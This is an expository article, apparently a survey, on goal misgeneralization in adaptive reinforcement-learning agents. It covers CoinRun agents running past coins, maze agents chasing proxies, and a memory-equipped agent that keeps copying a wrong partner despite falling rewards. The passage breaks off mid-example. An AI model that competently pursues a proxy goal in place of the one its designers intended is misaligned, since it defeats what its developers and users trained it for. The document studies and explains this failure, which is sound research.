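# Misgeneralized goal inference and misgeneralized fixed goals in adaptive agents

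## What it means for an adaptive agent to have the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a trained system in a new situation competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though the feedback in training was correct. In the simplest case, training gives the system one unintended goal, which it pursues everywhere. An adaptive agent, which changes its behaviour within an episode based on what it remembers observing, may instead infer its goal each time from its context. The context is everything the agent has observed so far that could bear on what it should do, such as partners, instructions, examples and rewards. If training gave the agent a flawed way of inferring its goal, it will infer the right goal in some contexts and a wrong one in others.

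### Policies, rewards and memory

Much of the research uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard vocabulary. The policy is the agent's rule for acting: it maps the state of the environment to a probability for each available action. The reward is a number that arrives after each action. An episode is one run, from a starting state to a time limit, after which the environment resets. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return,

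J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When the policy is a neural network, training means adjusting the network's numerical weights.

Suppose the weights stay as they are once training ends. A policy that responds only to the current state would then treat that state in the same way for ever, however badly things went the last time. Memory removes this limit. In RL², a design on which many later methods build, the network carries a memory m from step to step:

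mₜ = u(sₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁), aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ, mₜ).

The first equation updates the memory m based on the current state s, the last action a, the last reward r and the previous memory. The second gives the next action based on the state and memory. The weights in u and π don't change during the episode. Only m changes, and that is enough for an agent to try one door, find it locked and go to another.

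Training partly stores a way of learning in the weights. Beck and colleagues illustrate this with a robot chef that practises in many kitchens before a customer buys it. The pots are in a different place in each kitchen, so memorising one layout would be useless, and the robot has to learn how to find out about whichever kitchen it is in. In their setting, the memory may persist over several short runs on the same task, which together make up a "trial". They point out that the whole trial can be treated as one long episode, which then ends when the memory resets.

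A learned procedure of this kind fits the situations it was trained in. A difference between those situations and the ones it is used in is called distribution shift. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, model it as an intervention that gives some variables in the environment a new probability distribution and leaves the rest of the causal structure in place. In their example, a system that answers questions about weather reports is trained on temperatures that average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5, then is given reports from hotter countries, where temperatures average 20°C with a standard deviation of 4. Some shifts are harmless, but Beck and colleagues warn that tasks from outside the training distribution are a hard problem for RL²-type agents, because training on a narrow range of tasks may not produce a policy that works beyond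 it.

### Capabilities and goals

To say that an agent has kept its abilities but lost its goal, one needs a test for each. The definitions used most often here come from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). They provisionally define a model as capable of a task in some setting if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well there, relative to teaching it from scratch. Tuning could mean a little extra training or a better prompt. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view it, without any further tuning, as solving the corresponding task well. The model need not represent the goal internally or "desire" it.

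In their smallest example, which uses no neural network, an assistant learns to book flights for a customer, Alice, from her past bookings. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it is at night, then chooses the flight with the highest score. Alice's own weights are (−1, −5, −3), meaning she prefers cheap, direct, daytime flights. But in both training bookings she took the only non-stop flight on offer, so a very different set of weights predicts her choices equally well. The arithmetic for the first booking is as follows.

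| Flight on offer | Score with Alice's weights (−1, −5, −3) | Score with the learned weights (1, −5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, daytime | −13 | 3 |

Both columns rank the same flight first, so an assistant with the learned weights makes no mistakes in training but later books expensive night flights, which Alice likes least. It is still capable of serving her, since changing three numbers would be enough, but it could not choose the itinerary with the fewest daytime flights, for example, because it has no feature that counts them.

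According to Shah and colleagues, goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The intended goal is whatever the training reward correctly scores. Because the definition depends only on behaviour, several goals may fit the same behaviour, and in training both the intended goal and the unintended one do.

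Friedl and colleagues give a more recent formal definition. In it, the agent is optimal for the training objective U on every training distribution, but on new distributions it is optimal for some other objective Ũ and very suboptimal for U. They also prove that if a training environment is ambiguous between two such objectives, and the training method does not favor any of the agents that do equally well on it, training may produce the agent with the wrong objective. The choice of Ũ needs some restriction, because an objective that values all outcomes equally makes every policy optimal, and even a robot lying on its back would count as pursuing it. Shah and colleagues guard against this in their own examples by requiring the model to score near the optimum on some non-trivial task.

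That requirement separates goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization, in which the agent no longer does anything competent. Shah and colleagues give an example of the latter in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. When they flip the agent's visual observations vertically, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent. The capability test alone might not settle this case, since brief retraining could perhaps teach the agent to cope with flipped images. The case is not goal misgeneralization, because no sensible goal fits the agent's behaviour. An agent that does nothing or acts at random in this world also usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, whereas one that navigates skilfully to the wrong spheres can score far below zero.

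In less obvious cases, researchers have to check which kind of failure has occurred. To do this, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scores its agents on an unintended "proxy" goal that played no part in training. In one of its games, a mouse collects keys to open chests. The levels that distinguish the two goals have at most three reachable chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys is probably collecting keys for their own sake. Agents that scored badly on the true goal tended to score well on the proxy, as expected if they had kept their skills.

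The distinction also matters for remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of which outcomes earn reward. Improving the first model would probably make the agent less clumsy in new situations. But if the second is biased, improving the first can make matters worse, because the agent plans more effectively towards the wrong outcome. The paper prefers a stricter definition, under which an agent has a goal only if it selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes it favours. The behavioural definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require knowledge of the agent's internals, but for the same reason it doesn't explain what produces the behaviour.

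A wrongly specified reward is a different fault from either kind of misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a well-known case in which human judges rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The system learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping the ball, and the judges rewarded that too. Their feedback was mistaken. In goal misgeneralization, each piece of feedback is correct, but all of it together is still consistent with more than one goal. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), makes the same distinction. It defines misspecification as a stated objective that only imperfectly captures what the developer wants, and misgeneralization as a system learning a goal consistent with its training data and applying it incorrectly to new data. Both can happen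 at once, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes.

### A wrong goal or a wrong way of finding one

None of these definitions says where in an adaptive agent the error lies. A little notation helps. Let h be the history, that is, everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. An agent with a fixed goal acts as

π(h, g), with g constant,

and an agent that infers its goal acts as

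π(h, f(h)), with f learned in training.

Both agents are adaptive, because the h in the first slot lets them remember, for example, a locked door or an enemy's position. They differ in the second slot. The first agent uses its memory only to decide how to reach g, which stays the same whatever the history. The second also uses its memory to choose its goal, through a goal-inference procedure f that maps a history to a goal.

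The first agent fails because g is wrong. If g is a fixed proxy goal that matched the intended goal throughout training, the agent fails where the two goals differ, whatever the context contains. The second agent fails because f gives wrong values for some histories, though it may give correct values for others, including some that never occurred in training.

In the second case, a wrong goal does not always mean a defect in f. Early in an episode, the history may contain too little evidence to identify the task, so even an ideal agent has to guess. Beck and colleagues describe the best possible policy for a range of tasks as one that maximises expected return under uncertainty about which task it faces, and such a policy will sometimes guess badly. There is a defect in f when the evidence in h does not support the values f produces, especially when the agent keeps a goal after its own rewards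 have begun to count against that goal.

Some adaptive agents have a separate component that computes f, but others do not. Beck and colleagues distinguish "task inference" methods, which estimate the unknown task explicitly, from "black box" methods, which impose little or no structure and train the whole history-dependent policy at once. *MATE* (2026), which proposes a new form of memory for black-box agents, makes the same distinction. In a black-box agent, f describes how the agent's apparent goal varies with its history, much as a goal in Shah and colleagues' sense describes what the agent does. Even a task-inference method may not isolate f, because tasks can differ in their physics as well as their reward, and an estimate of the task then includes more than the goal.

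CoinRun, a simple platform video game, is a recurring example of a misgeneralized fixed goal in the literature. An agent trained on levels where the coin is always at the far end will run past a coin placed halfway and continue to the end. Its goal g is "reach the end of the level", and seeing the coin does not change it.

In the coloured spheres environment, an agent trained with a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order will keep following a new partner that visits them in an incorrect order, even as its reward falls. Its f takes the order from the partner's path, so it now gives the wrong order.

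There is an alternative to the second description. Shah and colleagues list imitation as that agent's single unintended goal, so one could object that the two kinds of failure are really the same.

An agent with a wrong fixed goal g and an agent with a faulty goal-inference procedure f can both score perfectly in training. Anyone who means to use either agent therefore needs to know which situations or histories would expose the fault before the agent does harm. Once the fault is known, they also need to know how to replace the goal or repair the procedure, and how to tell whether the repair works beyond the cases that prompted it.

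## How training settles on one fixed proxy goal

Correct rewards can fit more than one goal, as in the flight-booking example. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification. When it happens, something other than the reward determines which of those goals the agent learns.

### Rewards that fit more than one goal

Shah and colleagues describe training as a search over functions. Each setting θ of a network's weights defines a function from the agent's observations to its actions, and training searches for a setting that scores well on the training data. Suppose two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, score equally well there but lead to different actions in some situation that never came up in training. Which one training reaches depends partly on chance, such as the random initial weights. It also depends on inductive biases, which are the tendencies of a network and a training method to reach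 some solutions more readily than others. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish θ₁ from θ₂, since both would score equally well on that too.

Friedl and colleagues make this precise with a condition they call goal-environment ambiguity. Let S be the set of training distributions, U the training objective and Ũ some other objective. The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if,

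for every distribution σ in S, U and Ũ have the same set of optimal policies.

The condition concerns which policies are optimal and doesn't require equal rewards. Ũ could give twice as much reward as U for everything, and the environment would still be ambiguous between them. In one of the paper's examples, developers train a system to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. As long as the engineer makes no mistakes, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" have the same optimal policies. The optimal policies differ on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

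The proof that ambiguity allows goal misgeneralization starts with an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Because the training environment is ambiguous, the agent's policies there are also optimal for U, so training performance doesn't rule the agent out. If every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U under some new distribution, the agent will do very badly on U there too, while remaining fully competent at Ũ.

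The proof assumes that training is indifferent between this agent and one with the intended goal. By "indifferent", Friedl and colleagues mean that, as far as the developers know, the algorithm could return either agent. The result therefore shows that training could produce the wrong agent, but it doesn't show how likely that is. A strongly biased algorithm might always return the intended agent or always return the wrong one, and developers would need to know something about the bias to predict which.

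Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) offer some guesses about the bias in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that two conditions are necessary for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions that are useless elsewhere. A proxy must also correlate with the intended reward in training but much less so afterwards. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, so they think the outcome depends mostly on how easy the proxy is to learn. A proxy may be easier because it uses simpler features, or because it is "denser", meaning the agent succeeds at it more often. They compare this to evolution, which selects for reproductive success but produced humans who care more about things like food and love than about how many descendants they have.

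### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues were also the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization empirically in deep reinforcement learning. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and touching it ended the episode. A program generated 100,000 different levels so that the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a route, and training ran for 200 million steps. For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random reachable place, and the agent generally ran past it.

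They counted two outcomes separately. A capability failure meant the agent died or got stuck, which they measured on levels like those used in training. Goal misgeneralization meant the agent missed the coin but still reached the end, which they measured on levels with a randomly placed coin. An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so they also worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see.

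The trained agents missed the coin less often than this baseline, even when the coin had been at the end of every training level, so it seems to have had at least a small effect on what they did. "Run to the end" describes most of their behaviour, but they may also have been weakly attracted to the coin. The failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

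The goal the agent was pursuing instead is less obvious. "Move right" and "get to the end wall" fit the training levels and most of the test levels equally well. To separate them, the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right, which favours "move right".

The same test showed that two components of the trained system had learned different proxies for the same reward. The training algorithm, PPO, trains an "actor", which chooses actions, together with a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come and thereby guides the actor's learning. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, and fell once the agent was past it. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the presence of a visible coin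 made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. The actor and critic differed even though they came out of one training run and shared most of their visual processing. This suggests that even a perfect critic wouldn't guarantee an actor with the right goal. It also means that one can't simply infer the agent's goal from the critic.

Two maze experiments gave similar results. In one, a mouse trained on mazes with cheese in the upper right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. In the other, the training target was a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so the agent could not rely on position. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the designers wanted.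 If they wanted lines, the agent had learned the wrong goal, but nothing in training could have shown this.

### Proxies that were imperfect in training

In CoinRun, the proxy matched the intended goal in every training level, as the ambiguity condition requires. Other experiments show that agents can learn a proxy even when training contains some evidence against it.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on mazes with the cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right, instead of exactly in the corner, so "go to the corner" was no longer an optimal policy. These agents did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, and they improved as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

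In their keys-and-chests game, the proxy is a step toward the reward. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent had to look for keys to earn more reward. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it even spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. The agent probably learned to pursue keys because it can collect them more often than it can open chests, which makes "collect keys" an easier goal to learn, and pursuing that goal in training still earned most of the reward.

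Shah and colleagues produced a similar effect by changing only the length of the training episodes. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields. When a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear, so shields are useful only while monsters remain.

One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps. Monsters are almost always present that early, so "always prefer shields to apples" does nearly as well in training as the intended rule, "prefer shields while there are monsters". This was true even though the training rewards contained enough information to distinguish the two rules, since the agent gained points for eating apples and never for a shield.

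The researchers then ran the agent for 200 steps. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters after about 25 steps, so they cause the distribution shift themselves. The agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after this, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the later, monster-free part of the game, and it behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random.

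The 25-step agent only partly adopted the wrong goal. After the monsters were gone, it collected somewhat fewer shields and more apples than before, but it shifted less than the 200-step agent did. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum between the intended rule and the fully misgeneralized one. The CoinRun agents did slightly better than they would have if they couldn't see the coin. Together, these results suggest that a fixed proxy goal is often a matter of degree, with the agent giving too much weight to the proxy and too little to what its designers wanted.

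Exact ambiguity is enough to make goal misgeneralization possible, but these results show that it isn't necessary in practice, because real training stops short of the optimum. If a proxy earns nearly all the available reward, the remaining difference may be too small or too rare to change what the agent learns.

### What agents prefer after different training histories

The experiments above each examine one or a few proxies that the researchers had thought of in advance. Brown and Young (2026) were more systematic in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained many agents on slightly different goals and measured what each agent pursued when given a choice it had never faced in training.

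The agents navigate mazes of eight by eight cells, which they see as images. The goal is an object with a particular colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring), which gives 12 possible goals. Reaching it earns 1 point and ends the episode, while every other step loses 0.1 points. The researchers trained 12 agents on one goal each, then made copies of them and trained each copy further on one of the eight red or black goals. This added 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108.

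To test an agent, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one it reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. The 108 agents had never seen two objects in the same maze, and their training had given them no feedback on how to choose between them. The agents might well have acted erratically, or gone for whichever object was most like their latest goal.

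Brown and Young checked for erratic behaviour by asking whether one score per object could account for an agent's choices. They used the Elo formula, familiar from chess ratings, in which the probability of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

With this formula, 24 scores have to account for 276 pairs, which is possible only if an agent's choices are roughly consistent. No set of scores would fit an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. For each agent, the researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the favoured object in the remaining quarter, rotating until they had predicted every pair. Excluding near-ties, where the two objects' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time. This figure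 covers a larger set of 298 agents, 190 of which trained with distractors (extra objects that had no effect on reward) at some point.

An agent's choices among unfamiliar objects were thus fairly orderly. To find out which features influenced them, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all the objects that shared a feature. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross was the most influential shape. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But there were exceptions. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds, whereas one trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things.

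This helps resolve an apparent conflict with the earlier maze experiment, in which the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line and thus put colour before shape. Both experiments used PPO and convolutional networks, a standard type of network for images. Earlier work had found that such networks tend to classify images by shape, and Brown and Young attribute their own result to this tendency. But the tendency is evidently too weak to predict what an agent will do with an arbitrary pair of features. The particular shape and colour seem to matter, and a designer who assumed that agents generally favour shape would have wrongly predicted the agent's choice in the maze.

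The two-stage agents generally kept preferences from their first goal after training continued with a different one. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds at the end, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal ended up with much higher scores than in comparison agents whose first goal had a different feature in its place.

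When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first also interfered with learning the second. An agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is another case of underspecification, because an agent that already goes for red things will find most red crosses without learning anything about crosses, so the second stage puts little pressure on it to change. The training curves support this explanation. Performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered, but some agents' performance never dropped because they already valued a feature of the new goal.

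Brown and Young built a mathematical model of this process, which they call latent policy gradients. A simplified version is enough to show how it works. Let φ be a list with a 1 for each feature an object has and a 0 for each it lacks, and let w be a list of how much the agent values each feature. The value of an object is the sum of the values of its features, v = φ · w, and the probability that the agent goes for it when there is nothing else in the maze is 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until the goal's total value reaches some target T:

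w_new = w_old + ((T − v_old)/2) φ.

The 2 is there because each goal has two features, which share the increase equally. In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Setting T = 1 and starting from zero gives the following values.

| Training history | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
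| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the red cross is already worth 0.50 when the second stage begins, because the agent values red. Red and cross each gain half of the remaining 0.50. Diamond keeps its value because the update only changes the values of the current goal's features. The second stage neither rewards the agent for going to diamonds nor teaches it to stop. The last two rows differ even though the agents trained on the same two goals, which matches the order effects that Brown and Young observed when goals shared a feature.

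The full model has a single set of 57 parameters, fitted to all 298 agents. Its score measures how far its predictions were from the agents' actual choices, so lower is better. Random guessing scored 0.368, a version given only each agent's last goal scored 0.204, and the full model scored 0.151. A version given all the goals but not their order scored 0.153, almost as good as the full model. What an agent had trained on earlier therefore mattered a good deal for what it pursued later, but the order usually mattered little.

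These findings suggest that the constant g in a fixed-goal agent may be closer to a stable ranking of features than to a single object. What the agents in this study pursued in a given maze depended on what was there, but the ranking stayed the same across episodes because it was stored in the weights. The ranking could also contain leftovers from earlier training that had no effect on reward in the latest task, so the agent's designers would not have noticed them by watching the reward.

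It is unclear how far these results apply to other systems. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training, and they trained each agent from only one random starting point. They note that much longer training might weaken the influence of salient features and earlier goals. Their objects also divide neatly into a colour and a shape, which makes it reasonable to add up the values of features, but many goals people might give an AI system don't divide like this. Neither the scores nor the behavioural definition of a goal shows what inside the network produces the choices.

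A more basic limit for the study of adaptive agents is that the agents in these mazes and in CoinRun had no memory, so they could not infer a goal from what had happened earlier in the episode. Training settled on fixed goals, but it had no alternative that used the agent's history. We therefore can't infer from these experiments how often training would settle on a fixed goal in an agent that could remember a partner's route or its own past rewards.

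## How an agent learned to copy its partner, right or wrong

Unlike the maze and CoinRun agents, the agent in the coloured spheres environment has a memory, and it uses what it has seen during an episode to decide where to go. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) describes how the team built this agent, and *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) later presented the work in a journal. "Cultural transmission" here means picking up a behaviour by watching someone else and keeping it up after they have gone. The researchers succeeded in training an agent to learn from people this way without using any human data. But the agent also learns from partners who are wrong, and its training helps explain why.

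### A hidden order

The task takes place in a simulated three-dimensional world with bumpy ground. The agent has to go around some obstacles and jump over or crouch under others. Coloured spheres stand around the world, and the agent earns points by entering them in the right order. A program picks this order at random at the start of each episode and doesn't reveal it to the agent. The order is cyclic, so after the last sphere the agent returns to the first and goes round again. The reverse direction is equally correct. The rewards are as follows:

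- The first sphere the agent enters earns 1 point, whichever it is.
- Each later sphere earns 1 point if it comes next in the order.
- A wrong sphere costs 1 point, and the agent then continues as if that sphere were its first.
- Going back into the sphere it has just left earns nothing.

With n spheres there are (n − 1)! cyclic orders. Two of them are correct, so a random guess is right with probability

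2 / (n − 1)!.

For five spheres, this chance is 2/24, or 1 in 12. Taking the spheres one at a time gives the same figure. Any sphere can come first. The second must be one of the first sphere's two neighbours in the order, out of four remaining spheres. That choice sets the direction, so only one of the three remaining spheres is right for the third visit, and one of two for the fourth, which leaves the last sphere for the fifth. The chance is therefore 2/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/12. With six spheres, it falls to 1 in 60.

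With these odds, an agent that enters spheres at random over a long episode will lose more points than it gains, whereas one that avoids them loses nothing. Agents trained without a partner learned to avoid the spheres altogether. Knowing part of the order helps much less than knowing all of it. In one five-sphere game, a scripted bot averaged 23.5 points when it went round all five spheres, 12.6 when it kept to four of them and 8.3 when it kept to three.

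The agent perceives the world through a 14 × 14 grid of simulated laser beams. Each beam returns the type and distance of the object it hits and, for spheres, the colour. The agent also receives its own reward from the previous step as an input, but it doesn't observe its partner's rewards.

### The ingredients of training

In training, the agent shared its world with an expert, a scripted bot that knew the order and visited the spheres in one of the two correct directions. The agent's rewards depended only on the spheres it entered itself, so it earned nothing for following the expert. It learned to follow because the expert's path led to the right spheres.

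Training on reward teaches the agent to follow the expert only because the order is hidden. The team gives a short proof for a simplified case in which the agent sees everything that determines its reward and learns a separate value for every situation. The expert's behaviour then adds no information, so training on reward alone can't teach the agent to use it. In the spheres task, though, the expert's path is by far the easiest way to find out the order.

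The agent needs a memory to use that path later, so the team gave it an LSTM, a common design for networks with memory, with 512 units. When the researchers replaced the LSTM with a network of the same size that had no memory, the agent scored nothing.

Even an agent with memory may not remember the route, because it has no need to if its partner is always there. The team therefore made the expert vanish and reappear at random during each episode, which it calls expert dropout. At each of an episode's 1,800 steps, the probability of a switch was between 2 in 1,800 and 40 in 1,800, for an average of 2 to 40 switches per episode. An agent trained without dropout gained points sooner, because it could always rely on the expert, but it couldn't continue alone.

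The agent also had to learn to pay attention to the expert, so the team added an "attention loss", a training signal that penalised the agent for errors in predicting where its partner was. The agent made this prediction from its memory, and the penalty was the distance between the predicted position and the true one. Training used the true position only to compute this penalty, so the agent didn't need it afterwards. Agents trained without the attention loss treated the expert as background noise and failed the task. With it, the network developed individual neurons whose activity depended on whether the expert was present. But an agent can predict its partner's position perfectly without learning anything about whether the partner is right.

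Finally, the team varied the difficulty of the worlds to suit the agent's current ability, using a method called automatic domain randomisation. The program controlled seven settings: the size of the world, the density of two kinds of obstacle, the height and frequency of the bumps, the expert's speed, and how often the expert vanished or reappeared. According to the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, the program widened a setting's range when the agent was learning well from the expert at the edge of that range, and narrowed it when the agent was learning badly. An agent trained on a random mix of the same settings, without this progression, learned only half as well from its partner. An agent that faced the hardest settings from the start barely learned at all.

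The team named the finished agent MEDAL-ADR, after the initials of these ingredients. They describe the expert as less reliable in the later training tasks, referring to its speed and absences. None of the seven settings made the expert go to a wrong sphere.

### A score for learning from a partner

An agent that gets many points might have learned from its partner, or it might have worked out the order alone. To distinguish these cases, the Cultural General Intelligence Team compares the agent's points in three versions of the same task. Let A_full be the agent's points when the expert stays for the whole episode, A_half its points when the expert leaves halfway, and A_solo its points with no expert at all. If the expert itself earns E points, the cultural-transmission score is

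CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E.

Suppose the expert earns 20 points. Three idealised agents would then score as follows.

| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the order alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows the expert but forgets the route | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows the expert and remembers the route | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

The score measures how much the agent gains from its partner, not how well it does the task. An agent that needs no help gets a 0, and so does one that never earns a point. The team notes that scores in the middle of the range are a little ambiguous, because an agent that follows and remembers imperfectly can get the same score as one that follows perfectly and remembers nothing.

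The team used this score to evaluate agents and control training difficulty. The program widened a range when the score rose above 0.85 and narrowed it when the score fell below 0.75. Since the expert in these comparisons was always right, an agent could get a perfect score by copying it unconditionally.

### From following to experimenting

The team first trained an agent in a simple version of the task, with four spheres on flat ground, no obstacles and no adaptive difficulty. The agent's cultural-transmission score rose and then fell during training, and the researchers divide this rise and fall into four phases.

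At first, the agent explored and learned to move around without earning many more points. It then learned to follow the expert, raising its score to 0.75. In the third phase, it began to remember the route and continue when the expert was absent, and its score approached 1.

In the fourth phase, the score fell back towards 0 while the agent's points continued to rise. The agent had learned to experiment. It tried spheres, used the rewards to work out the order, then went round more efficiently than the expert. The researchers never saw this behaviour in agents that hadn't learned from a partner. They suggest that following the expert gave the agent a good starting point for learning to experiment.

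Adaptive difficulty prevented the fourth phase. In another run, the worlds started at the same size, but each time the score passed 0.8, the program raised their maximum width by a metre, up to a limit of 37 metres. The agent went through the first three phases as before, but its score then stayed above 0.7 for the rest of training. By the time it might have learned to manage alone, the worlds had become harder, presumably because each wrong guess now meant a longer walk. Following the expert therefore remained the better strategy.

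The researchers wanted an agent that was good at learning from others, so they deliberately kept the tasks hard enough that the expert always knew something useful that the agent didn't. They considered the fourth phase interesting but left it for future work. MEDAL-ADR trained for more than 300 hours, at about 4 million steps an hour, under a program that kept its score roughly between 0.75 and 0.85. One criterion for choosing which saved version of the agent to analyse was an average score of at least 0.80.

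As a result, training discouraged the agent from learning to test its guesses about the order against its own rewards, a skill it would need with a wrong partner. An agent in the fourth phase does this, but MEDAL-ADR had little reason to learn it because it could get the order from the expert. Even so, an agent in the fourth phase might also have followed a wrong partner. It too had trained only with partners who were right, so it might have experimented when alone and followed whenever a partner was present.

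### Tests with a partner who is right

The researchers then checked whether MEDAL-ADR was learning the order from its partner. An agent might do better with a partner present for another reason, such as the sight of the partner prompting it to start moving. They borrowed a test from research on imitation in animals, in which a problem has two equally good solutions and the animal sees only one demonstrated. If the animal then tends to use the solution it saw, it probably learned it from the demonstration.

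The spheres task has two equally good solutions because the agent can go round in either direction. The team ran 1,000 trials in total, using pairs of episodes in which the expert demonstrated opposite directions. Every correct lap the agent completed was in the direction the expert had shown. This is strong evidence that the agent used information from the expert's path, since an agent with its own preferred direction would have matched the expert only about half the time.

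The agent also remembered what it had seen, and it kept scoring well for several 900-step periods after the expert left, beyond the 1,800-step length of its training episodes. It could learn from a person too, though the team tested this only with recordings of one of its own members. In worlds with four spheres and no obstacles, its cultural-transmission score with these recordings reached 0.85. The best agents had never trained on games with four spheres or in worlds as large as the test worlds.

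With six spheres, the agent could follow the expert perfectly but remembered the route well only if the route didn't cross itself. Its memory also became less reliable as the worlds grew larger. When the ground and the obstacles were both much more difficult than in training, the agent could still follow the expert but could no longer remember the route.

In another test, the expert knew the right order but sometimes moved at random. The agent had never encountered this in training, but it could still learn and remember the route with up to 30% noise. At 50% noise, it could still do the task, but only while the expert was there to follow. Above that, the expert's behaviour was too erratic to be useful.

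A noisy expert still visits the spheres in roughly the right order, because its random movements don't consistently lead to any particular wrong sphere. An agent can succeed by copying the overall route and ignoring the deviations, without having to consider whether the route itself is wrong. Success with a noisy expert therefore doesn't show that the agent could cope with unreliable partners in general.

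### Tests with a partner who is wrong

The Cultural General Intelligence Team also recorded a few episodes in which the partner's route was wrong. In one, the partner visited the spheres in the correct order for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect order. The agent kept following the partner, even though it had already earned points for the correct order and could have continued it from memory, as it does when the expert leaves.

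In another episode, the partner showed an incorrect route for the first half and then left, and the agent kept following that route alone. The agent had therefore stored the wrong route and was not just staying close to whoever was nearby. These plots each show a single episode, so they show that the behaviour can occur but not how often.

It is also unclear whether the agent remembered a path through the world or the order of the spheres. The team notes that moving the spheres when the partner leaves, while keeping their order the same, would settle the question. Only an agent that remembered a path would then go to the wrong places.

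Shah and colleagues tested wrong partners more systematically. They paired MEDAL-ADR with an expert, a bot that acted at random, and an anti-expert that always went to an incorrect next sphere. The worlds had five spheres and a variety of obstacles, and the partner stayed for the whole episode. The researchers averaged each pairing's results over 100 runs with different random seeds. The agent kept following the anti-expert and did far worse than a random policy.

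Shah and colleagues point out that the agent could in principle have realised its mistake, because it observed its rewards. Suppose, for example, that the correct order is A, B, C, D, E. The agent starts with 12 possible orders, counting an order and its reverse as one. An expert might visit A, B, C, D, while an anti-expert might visit A, C, E, B. An agent that followed either one exactly would receive the following rewards.

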